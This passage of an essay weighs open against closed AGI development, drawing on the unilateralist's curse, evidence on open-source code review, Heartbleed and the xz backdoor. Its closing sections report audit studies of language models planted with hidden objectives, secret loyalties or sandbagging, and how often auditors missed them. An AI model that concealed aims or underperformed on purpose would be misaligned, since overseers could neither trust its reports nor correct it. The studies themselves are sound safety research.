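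The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He wrote that if anybody at all could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than we have any right to expect. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, and worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test it for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't think about this and wants to finish first. Hibbard later declined to trust the essay's Dr. Good.

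Dr. Amoral wins any fair race against Dr. Good because he skips the testing. The hope had always been that the smartest researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good's team an advantage. But if that team publishes what it discovers, Dr. Amoral can download the better researchers' work and switch it on. As Alexander puts it, the most careless person in the world then determines the speed of AI research.

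This adds to the 2010 version. A norm among talented developers can hold back a reckless project only while the project needs their talent, and publishing their code lets the project use their work without them. Hibbard's hope that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects has the same weakness, since a secret project could start from the open community's code.

Alexander opened his essay with a parable. In the 1920s, a group of physicists and wealthy backers fears that one country will control the world's uranium and use atomic bombs to rule. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, although a small mistake in building it will destroy half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The parable assumes that the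 usual mistake is fatal to everyone, which is what the two sides disagree about. The inventors in the parable also publish a finished recipe without asking anyone to check it.

Alexander did not discuss review by outsiders in the rest of the essay either. The benefit he weighed against the risk was that nobody could gain too much power by being the only one to have AI. He thought this benefit was real if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, but worthless after a hard takeoff, when nobody would "have" the AI. So he answered Altman much more fully than he answered Hibbard, who wanted openness partly to find mistakes.

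He also worried less about concentrated power than Hibbard did. He noted that competitors had overtaken Microsoft after it once looked unstoppable, and that governments tend to act against companies that become too strong. He thought even a world run by Google would be nowhere near as bad as human extinction. Someone who thinks dictatorship more likely than extinction could accept his reasoning about Dr. Amoral and still prefer openness.

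OpenAI's founders discussed the essay by email early in 2016. Alexander later qualified his position in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He wrote that he and the other objectors hadn't known about compute, training or scaling, and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. If they had leaked, anyone with a copy could have become their own leading laboratory.

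### Counting launches and discoveries

Critics worry about the number of copies because each additional holder raises the chance that someone will launch an unsafe version. Suppose that *n* people hold a copy and that each independently launches an unsafe version with probability *p*. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one launch is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten holders, 63% for a hundred, and nearly 100% for a thousand. To keep it at 10% with a hundred holders, *p* would have to be only about 0.1%. Roughly, when the number of holders doubles, *p* has to halve to keep the overall risk the same.

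Some holders are less careful than others. If ninety-nine people each have a 0.1% chance of launching the system and one has a 50% chance, the chance that someone launches it is about 55%, and making the ninety-nine even more careful would barely reduce it. But holders' decisions are not independent. People who read the same warnings may all hold back, which makes the risk lower than the formula predicts. And *n* includes only those who can get the system running, perhaps a tiny fraction of those who download it.

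The case for review has the same mathematical form. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent reviewers will notice it. But finding the flaw prevents the damage only if everyone who has the code heeds the warning, because a single launch is enough to cause it.

A toy example combines the two effects. An AGI has a fatal flaw, and everyone who has a copy will launch it unless warned. Each reader has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and each holder has a 1% chance of ignoring a warning. A closed team of five, which makes one decision as a group, finds the flaw and stops about 5% of the time. If the team publishes to a hundred people, the chance that someone finds the flaw rises to 63%, but the chance that all hundred heed the warning is only 37%. Multiplying these gives a 23% chance that nobody launches the AGI,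 which is much better than the closed team's 5%. With a thousand people, someone will almost certainly find the flaw, but at least one holder will almost certainly ignore the warning and launch the AGI anyway.

In this example the safest number of copies is about seventy, which gives a 25% chance of escape. If holders are ten times less likely to ignore a warning, the safest number rises to about 240 and the chance of escape to 72%. Stronger developer norms therefore justify wider sharing in the model, but if each holder has any fixed chance of ignoring a warning, the norms will eventually fail as the number of copies grows.

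By this arithmetic, the best arrangement is for many people to review the code and very few to hold it. A hundred reviewers examining one team's code would find the flaw 63% of the time, and only that team would have to heed the warning. This is the 2010 critic's controlled environment, and somebody would still have to decide who counts as trustworthy. Goertzel and Pitt did not want to give a self-appointed elite that kind of power.

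### When every holder means well

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group in which everyone wants the best for humanity can still take harmful actions too often. When each member can act alone, the one who most overrates the action tends to take it. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

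One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is very close to the argument for open AI. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, much the same complaint as Hibbard's. They accepted that publication might help other countries get the bomb but judged the benefit greater. Bostrom and colleagues thought it perhaps too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They were surer that Thomas Austin had made one. Many other people could have introduced rabbits to Australia and had not, but in 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two from Europe because he thought a few could do little harm.

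In the model behind these cases, an action has a true value that nobody knows, and each person's estimate equals that value plus a random error. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero. Suppose launching an AGI is worth −1, so nobody should do it, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person launches only if their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five people launches is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. If the launch is worth −2, each person launches only about 2% of the time, but the risk that someone does is still 11% with five people and 90% with a hundred.

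Nobody in this model is biased, and the average of a hundred estimates would be very close to the truth. The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that a majority vote, by contrast, becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. A large open community could therefore judge very well by majority vote whether an AGI is safe, yet be very bad at keeping an unsafe one switched off, because any single member could run it.

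Closed projects face the same problem, because any member who can copy the code out of the building can publish it. One member who strongly favors openness can therefore make that decision for everyone. Once the code is public, many more people can decide to launch the system.

Bostrom and colleagues recommended a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. One of the three ways they gave of following it is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before acting. This may be slow, and it fails if they can't identify one another or if the information is what they are afraid to release. People who download public code often can't identify one another, and a defector could also learn from a serious discussion of an AGI's flaws.

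A person can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone. One person's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, so each person should estimate what the action is probably worth given that all the others think it a bad idea. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting is an estimate above 0.54 with two people and above 1 with four. The paper expresses doubt that people could do these calculations in practice.

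The remaining approach is to let the group decide, which they summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought." People can obey existing laws and customs, follow a majority vote, or follow the result they think a vote would produce. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards action, though nobody is likely to adopt it. American microbiologists set a better precedent in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA to discuss the risks together, resuming only after participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. In AI, a vote among the people who hold a copy would restrain only those willing to accept defeat, and national law would leave each country free to act on its own estimate.

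*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, defends the second approach and argues, against a common reading of the paper, that the risk rises to certainty only if people naively follow their own impressions. Its example is a group deciding whether to write a potentially dangerous paper. If everyone else followed their impressions, a rational person would infer from the others' silence that they thought the paper harmful, and would stay silent too. But if everybody reasons that way, nobody can infer anything from the silence. The post's solution is for people with a favourable impression to write the paper only some of the time.

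If fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time and dislike both kinds of mistake equally, each person with a favourable impression should write the paper with a probability of about 15%. This reduces the chance that a harmful paper appears from about 99% to 43%. Talking to each other and taking a majority vote helps far more, since the vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. These figures don't apply to a group with defectors, because the calculation assumes that all fifteen people are equally conscientious.

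Others think that acting unilaterally has usually done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, among them Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a principle of conformity would add to the pressures that already discourage dissent. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved history. The post also claims that well-meaning people play at most a minor part in spreading weapons technology, which is hard to reconcile with the case of *The Progressive*. One commenter thought that the curse might suddenly stop being good, because newer technologies can do irreversible damage. Another proposed that people think unilaterally but act multilaterally.

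Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that the curse is serious where no later stage would catch an individual's error. Society often has institutions that do this. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should normally pass it on despite signs of side effects, because years of trials will follow, many of them meant to detect danger. Armstrong named three situations where the curse is serious, which were small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI was all three at once. On his account, publishing AGI code would be much less worrying if anyone who downloaded it had to complete something like drug trials before launching it.

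### Goertzel's reply: openness changes which AGI gets built

In March 2016, Goertzel answered people alarmed by the petition for transparent AI. He argued that an open project and a closed one would build different AGIs, and that the open project's would probably be better. The critics were imagining one finished AGI and asking who should hold it. He granted that any particular AGI might be safer with a chosen group than in public hands, depending on how good the group was, how many clever but irresponsible people there were, how much hardware the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over the secret.

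Besides the wide range of contributors, he pointed to the lack of a commercial goal. Even a harmless business goal can make a team overlook certain risks and promising directions. Open-source developers have a good record with operating systems and other technically subtle software, and he thought AGI was more like that than like user interfaces, which companies do better. A small, high-minded group that wanted to work separately could still fork the open code and perfect its own version, but a reckless group could do the same.

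His argument also assumed that AGI would be a large system of many different components, built up over years. A company would struggle to keep such a system secret while employees came and went, and outsiders could improve the parts that no business cared about. If AGI instead depended on one simple trick, he saw a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, provided that one trusted the people who knew it.

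Goertzel therefore wanted people to compare three odds:

- that a nasty group gets an AGI and things go wrong;
- that a group with broadly good intentions gets one and things go wrong;
- that a group with narrow goals, such as profit or national security, gets one and things go wrong.

He admitted that openness seems to increase the first. If openness also produces more robust and beneficial AGIs, then closed development increases the other two, especially the third. The public's reaction could also cause problems. People would be more likely to see a company's secret AGI as a tool for manipulating them, and a secret military AGI could start an arms race.

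This is a substantive answer to the simplest form of the objection. A well-tested system held by many groups could be safer than a badly designed one held by a single company, and the critics had mostly assumed that the system would be the same in both cases. However, he gave no numbers, and the three odds are not alternatives under open development, because all three kinds of group hold the AGI at the same time and their risks accumulate. Suppose a closed AGI with one owner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If ten groups hold an open AGI and their failures are independent, each group's chance can be at most about 2.2%, roughly a ninth as high, for the total to stay at 20%.

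The comparison favours Goertzel more if disasters come mainly from flaws in the shared design. Either every copy has the flaw or none does, so ten copies may be hardly more dangerous than one, and better design and review could easily make up for wider access. If disasters come mainly from what people do to their own copies, each copy adds risk, and a defector can remove whatever made the original beneficial while keeping the abilities that the open community gave it. Goertzel's reply would work against a defector only if removing the good behaviour would ruin the rest of the system, and he did not argue that it would.

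## Whether many reviewers find the dangerous flaws in open code

Goertzel's reply is strongest if outside reviewers remove flaws from the design that every copy shares. Nobody has been able to test this on an AGI, but researchers have studied security flaws in ordinary software for more than twenty years. They mostly count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a machine. Like a dangerous flaw in an AGI, a vulnerability can exist in a program that seems to work well, so people rarely find it just by using the software.

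Linus's law depends on people reading the code, and on some of them having the skill to recognise the flaw. Their mistakes also have to be fairly independent, because a hundred readers with the same blind spot are hardly better than one. Then somebody has to repair the flaw, and the people running the program have to install the repair.

### How long flaws survive

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They gathered 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched the project's records for the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998, and half of those survived for at least another 2.6 years.

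Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that about two-thirds of them had been found by the end. This is decent evidence that review can gradually remove a program's flaws. But vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or how hard, so the drop may reflect declining interest in OpenBSD. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

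In the largest measurement, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated when each of 5,914 vulnerabilities entered the code of eleven open-source projects. They checked their method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known. The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

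These lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw has about the same chance of being found next year whether it is new or five years old. The chance that a flaw is still there after *t* days is about e^(−*t*/1501), which gives 78% after one year, 30% after five and 9% after ten. The true figures are higher, because the data include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

Suppose an open project finishes an AGI and gives the world a year to examine it before anyone runs it. At the average rate in these projects, reviewers would have about a 22% chance of finding a given serious flaw in that time. If the design had three such flaws, the chance of finding all three would be about 1%, assuming the discoveries are independent. These estimates may be too low, because an AGI about to be launched would probably attract far more attention than ordinary software. But the attention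 would have to be many times greater for a year to be enough.

The average age of flaws at repair also rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that they were introducing few new flaws and working through the old ones. The latter should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. They also saw no effect on Linux from modern fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Open-source projects adopted these tools widely around 2016.

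### Many writers and many readers

A project with many contributors doesn't necessarily have many reviewers. To find out whether a crowd of developers improves security or whether there can be "too many cooks in the kitchen", Meneely and Williams (2009) compared known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability, according to *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues.

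This result counts people who wrote code, although it is often quoted against Linus's law, which is mainly about people who look for faults in code. A large, central and complicated file will attract many developers, contain many mistakes and interest many bug hunters, even if no developer makes it worse. The result does undermine the habit of citing a long list of contributors as evidence that a program is safe.

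The 2021 study identified 2,193 people and organisations behind 4,756 vulnerability reports for Linux, the Apache web server, the PHP programming language and Mozilla's software, including Firefox. About 80% of the reports came from a dedicated 20% of the reporters. First-time reporters contributed significantly every year, and most reporters did not belong to the organisation behind the project.

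This is the best evidence for the defenders of open code. Strangers do find serious flaws, in numbers no small team could match. However, all four projects are among the most widely used software in the world. Companies pay people to search them, and a researcher who finds a vulnerability in Firefox gains money or reputation. An AGI project with a few dozen followers can't expect as many reviewers just by publishing its code.

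### What one reviewer catches

Experiments with planted flaws can measure skill more directly, because the researchers know what there is to find. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a code change with two planted flaws. One wrote sensitive personal information into a log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Of 33 developers who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Other groups received the same request plus a security checklist, which did not improve the results.

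That one request greatly reduces the number of reviewers a project needs. If reviewers work independently, a project would need about 99 uninstructed reviewers for a 95% chance that somebody notices the first flaw, but only five who are asked to look for security problems. For the second flaw, it would need thirteen uninstructed reviewers or four instructed ones. The figure of 99 is rough because only one uninstructed developer noticed the first flaw. Still, the comparison suggests that an open AGI project would gain more from asking a few people to look for dangerous flaws than from attracting a crowd to read the code for other reasons.

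Developers often miss a security flaw even when they know the code contains one. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), gave 146 developers code with one of two flaws. The first allowed SQL injection, a standard example in security textbooks, in which someone types a database command into a form and the program carries it out. The second was in a program for buying extra days of holiday. It accepted negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus ten days and be paid for them. Of the 80 developers who reviewed the first flaw, 52 found it, compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second. The researchers then told the developers who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. Sixty still could not find it.

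The holiday flaw is simpler than SQL injection and easy to understand once someone points it out. Developers apparently missed it because it didn't match a familiar pattern. A fatal flaw in the first AGI wouldn't match one either, so the lower detection rate is probably the better guide to how often reviewers would find it, and even that rate may be too high.

It is harder to establish whether reviewers' mistakes are independent. In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the easy flaws in a program, which make up half the total, and nobody can find the rest. The average reviewer then finds 25% of the flaws. If reviewers had a 25% chance of finding every flaw, ten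 of them would together find about 94%, but here they find only about 50%, and adding more reviewers would help very little.

Review does seem to help in practice. Braz and colleagues cite Thompson and Wagner, who studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. But Braz and colleagues also cite a finding that only about 1% of reviewers' comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws.

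### Heartbleed

The best-known failure of open review occurred in OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012, its developers released a version with a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that its connection to another still works. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys.

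For two years anyone could have read the faulty lines, but few people had a reason to. One programmer had written the feature, another had reviewed it, and the project had almost no full-time staff. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL announced it in April 2014. The following February, Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, asked at a conference why open-source code still had such damaging holes if Linus's law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

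After Heartbleed, companies that had used OpenSSL for free began paying for work on it. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes per month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. This strongly supports part of Linus's law, since people found many more flaws once they started looking. It also shows that a short list of known flaws can make a quiet project look more secure than it is, as it did for OpenSSL before 2014.

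The Heartbleed bug lasted a little over two years, much less than the seven-year average for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, though it is usually described as a case of extraordinary neglect. It became famous because of the damage it could do. After it was announced, each affected server remained exposed until its owner installed the fix, and some owners took months or years. This delay mostly harmed the slow owners and their customers, whereas one careless holder of an AGI could endanger everybody.

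### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an honest mistake. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered a deliberate flaw in xz Utils, a small compression package included in most Linux systems. He noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to a backdoor, hidden code that would let anyone with a particular key run commands on affected machines.

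One of the project's maintainers had planted the backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful patches in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the volunteer in charge was too slow and urged him to share the work. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing the software. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed them.

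Linus's law assumes that nobody is trying to fool the reviewers. Jia Tan was trying to fool them, and the community's usual signs of good character, such as years of patient and competent work, helped the attack succeed. This is a problem for the idea that a small community with shared ethics can protect an AGI project, because a newcomer can learn how such a community behaves and imitate it for as long as necessary.

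Openness also helped to stop the attack. Freund had never worked on xz, but he could examine its source to find the cause of the delay and publish his findings. Other people then used the public history to check everything Jia Tan had done. The backdoor was caught about five weeks after the first infected release, before it had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions. A malicious employee could plant something similar in a closed program, and an outsider who noticed a delay there would find it much harder to explain.

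But Freund found the backdoor by running the program. He looked at the code only afterward, and might never have done so if the attacker had written something faster. Many serious flaws are found this way, when a program misbehaves and someone curious notices. An AGI project couldn't rely on this kind of discovery in a hard takeoff, when finding a flaw on the first run may already be too late.

Maintainers cannot treat every contribution as a possible attack, so they rely partly on the sender's reputation. In 2021, Linux maintainers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing because researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed patches to see whether they would notice. The maintainers then re-reviewed the university's earlier contributions, which they had accepted largely in good faith.

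### AI systems as reviewers

The shortage of skilled readers is easing because AI systems can now search code for flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Together, the finalists found 54 of the 70 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The finalists missed 23% of the planted flaws, a rate that studies of past vulnerabilities cannot measure because the total number of flaws is unknown.

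In April 2026, Anthropic reported more dramatic results. Within a few weeks, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the project Ozment and Schechter had chosen to study for its attention to security. The flaw must have entered the code around 1999, so it was there for nearly all of the period they studied. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*.

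These discoveries confirm that decades of open review had left serious flaws in place, even in well-regarded projects, but they also mean that future reviewers will miss fewer of them. A project that could never attract a hundred experts can now have a model read every file and tell it each time to look for security problems, an instruction that made a large difference in the 2022 experiment. Heartbleed is therefore weaker evidence against open review than it once was, because it reflects the human effort available in 2012.

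A thousand runs of one model are less independent than a thousand different reviewers, however, because the runs share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. OpenAI's Codex Security independently flagged code matching four of the six vulnerabilities that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, repaired in one 2026 release, but apparently not the other two. Using several different models alongside human reviewers should work better than running one model many times.

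Fixing flaws has become harder than finding them, and more reviewers help little if maintainers can't keep up with their reports. When SecureWorld described the Mythos results, thousands of findings were still in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw private while developers fix it. Volunteers must also separate real reports from invented ones. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after people sent them large numbers of worthless reports written by AI.

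Attackers can run the same search. Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, and Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first. The company warned, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic therefore kept the best new tool for reviewing open code closed, for much the same reason critics gave for keeping AGI closed.

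It is also unclear how far this success would carry over to AGI. Most of the celebrated flaws are of familiar kinds, and a system can confirm many of them by making the program crash. Nobody has a comparable test for a goal that seems harmless now and becomes dangerous when the AGI is more capable. (A trained model also lacks readable source code for its most important behaviour, which is a separate difficulty.)

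### How many people read OpenCog

No one seems to have published a count of the people who read OpenCog's code. The available figures mostly cover people who wrote it, such as the eleven interns in the summer of 2008. Contributors are an imperfect substitute for reviewers, because an intern may study one component closely and ignore the rest, and a critic may read all the code without contributing to it.

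Outsiders may not have been able to run all of the early OpenCog code. Under a post by Alexander Kruel on LessWrong, a commenter claimed to have tried to contribute and found that nobody outside could compile the program, because huge parts still belonged to Goertzel's company, Novamente, and were missing. Someone else replied that the commenter's name appeared nowhere in a complete archive of the OpenCog mailing lists. The exchange doesn't settle whether the claim was true, but if a release leaves out important parts, outside reviewers can't examine how they work with the rest.

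There is no real figure, but the experimental results give a rough sense of scale. Suppose each attentive reader has a 3% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, as uninstructed developers did with the leaking log. A hundred readers would then have a 95% chance of finding it, and ten readers a 26% chance. If the flaw were ten times harder to see, those chances would fall to 26% and 3%. OpenCog probably never had a hundred people reading its whole design for signs of danger.

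OpenCog never came close to the abilities that worried its critics, so reviewers had no fatal flaw to find. Its harmless record is therefore no evidence that they would have found one had it existed.

### The comparison with closed code

A defender of open code can fairly answer that closed projects also have flaws and that, as Goertzel and Pitt argued, they have fewer critics to find them. The example of OpenSSL does not refute this, because a neglected closed library might have been worse.

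The available data do not show a clear security advantage for either open or closed software. *Is open source security a myth*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compared vulnerability records for both and found no significant difference in how vulnerabilities were disclosed or how vendors patched them. Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in the rate of new vulnerability reports for two closed systems, Windows NT and Solaris, or for the open system FreeBSD.

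Neither comparison can settle the matter, because closed vendors can repair a flaw without ever reporting it, while an open project's repairs are public. Counts of known flaws may therefore make closed software look safer than it is. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can test a closed program without its source code.

Vulnerabilities lasted 758 days on average in Chromium and 3,169 in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, although anyone can read the code of both. Part of the gap may come from the age of the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues found to be closely related to how long flaws last. But Google also pays people to work on Chromium's security, which suggests that skilled attention matters more than whether the code is public. A rich closed laboratory could therefore pay for more of that attention than a small open project attracts.

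An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could plant the same flaws in several similar programs, publish some of them, and give the others to closed teams with a known budget. They would record how many people read each program, for how long, and what share of the flaws they found before a fixed date. For the results to apply to AGI, the planted flaws would have to include mistakes in a system's goals as well as ordinary coding errors. The researchers would also need to know who found each flaw first and whether that person reported it, because a hostile reader can find a flaw and keep quiet.

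## Whether a trained model can be inspected as source code can

Programmers wrote every line of OpenSSL's code, and a reviewer who spotted the Heartbleed flaw could point to the missing check and explain what would happen without it. The case for open AGI rests on confidence in reviewing programs like this. Whether that confidence is justified for an AGI depends on how much of its behaviour its code specifies.

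### How much of OpenCog a reviewer could have read

OpenCog was fairly well suited to this kind of inspection. Goertzel and Pitt recommended that designers write down one or more "top goals", that the AGI work out subgoals from them, and that these goals govern a significant part, but not all, of its activity. OpenCog would store its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of weighted links between concepts, where developers could put ethical rules before the system learned anything. A reviewer could read the goals and rules and object to them.

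But Goertzel and Pitt conceded that an explicit goal system gives "no guarantee" that the AGI will pursue those goals, because other processes inside it might work against them. OpenCog would also have implicit goals, stored only as records of its habits. Much of its character would come from teaching by human players in a virtual world, who would reward and correct it. It would start out seeking its teacher's approval. Two people could therefore run identical code, teach it differently, and end up with AGIs that behave very differently in ways a review of the code would not show.

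They hoped that a community of AGIs would correct any member that went wrong, and thought this would be easier if the AGIs could inspect one another's thoughts. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down knowledge as explicit logic, was ideal for this purpose, but most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could reach AGI on affordable computers. OpenCog combined explicit logic with a part that worked more like a neural network, and each copy would form concepts from its own experience that might match no existing word. In 2012, the mechanism for translating concepts between copies had been designed but not built.

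Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed publishing the code that states what an AGI is supposed to optimise and withholding the code that does the optimising. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values, without giving a defector a system to run. This is a neat compromise for a system that has its goal written in its code and reliably follows it, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are not built that way.

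### What there is to read in a neural network

A large language model is a neural network, which passes text through many layers of arithmetic. Programmers write the general form of the arithmetic, but training sets the parameters, or weights, billions of numbers that nobody chooses individually. The training goal can be as simple as predicting the next word or raising a score for good answers, and reading that goal reveals little about what the network learned in order to meet it.

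To compare methods of investigating models, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 variants of Meta's Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some variants invent citations about AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 have the same architecture, so the same code can run them, and a reviewer who read only that code would find no difference between them.

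A developer can publish more than code, and each part helps with a different kind of check:

- **Code** shows how the developer filtered the data, what training rewarded, and whether the surrounding software has ordinary vulnerabilities.
- **Weights** let reviewers run the model in private, measure its internal activity, and retrain it to see what changes. They also give a defector a working system.
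- **Training data** shows what examples the model learned from. In an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checking the data flagged planted examples of a hidden loyalty that questioning the finished model mostly missed.
- **A training record**, with saved intermediate versions and test results, could show when a behaviour appeared and whether the developer changed course after a bad test.

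With all four, a wealthy reviewer could try to repeat the training and see whether it produced the same model. Even a model's creators find this hard to do reliably.

### The dispute over "open-source AI"

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release not only the parameters, such as weights, but also the complete code for training and running the system and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

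Most well-known downloadable models do not meet this definition. Volunteers who tested it passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, all research models, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The four that failed are better described as open-weight models, meaning that people can download the parameters whether or not the code and training data are public. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, said the data requirement goes well beyond what most AI companies offer, according to The Decoder.

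Others thought the requirement too weak. A developer must share the data it legally can and say where to get data that others can obtain, but it may withhold the rest, such as medical records, if it describes that data in detail. Critics argued that releasing anything less than all the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative answered in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also denied that training data is source code, since people don't necessarily need the data to modify a trained model. An article on All Things Open made a similar point, that source code gives explicit instructions while data influences a model through patterns.

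The Initiative is probably right about modification, but a safety reviewer needs to study the model, and the Initiative itself says that training data is important for that. Its definition takes its test from software, where the developer must supply the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. The definition protects the right to fork, which is also the right a defector uses, and leaves safety to separate discussions. An open-weight release supports the review argument less well, because it gives the defector everything needed to run and retrain the model but doesn't give the reviewer the data in which Lamerton and Roger's check found the problem.

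### Searching a model for a planted aim

The closest direct test of reviewing a trained model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to seek high scores from its training process by means its developers would not want, and then trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three identified the aim.

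Access to the weights and training data appears to have mattered. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the team that had both found the aim, while the team that could only send the model messages through an API, a company's online connection to its model, did not. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but interpretability methods, which study a network's internal computations, could recover the aim.

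This is encouraging for reviewers, but the sample is small. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. Success came with access to both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which was needed. The game also included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, meaning they perform worse on a test than they could. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that had odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internal activity, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the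 sandbaggers. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

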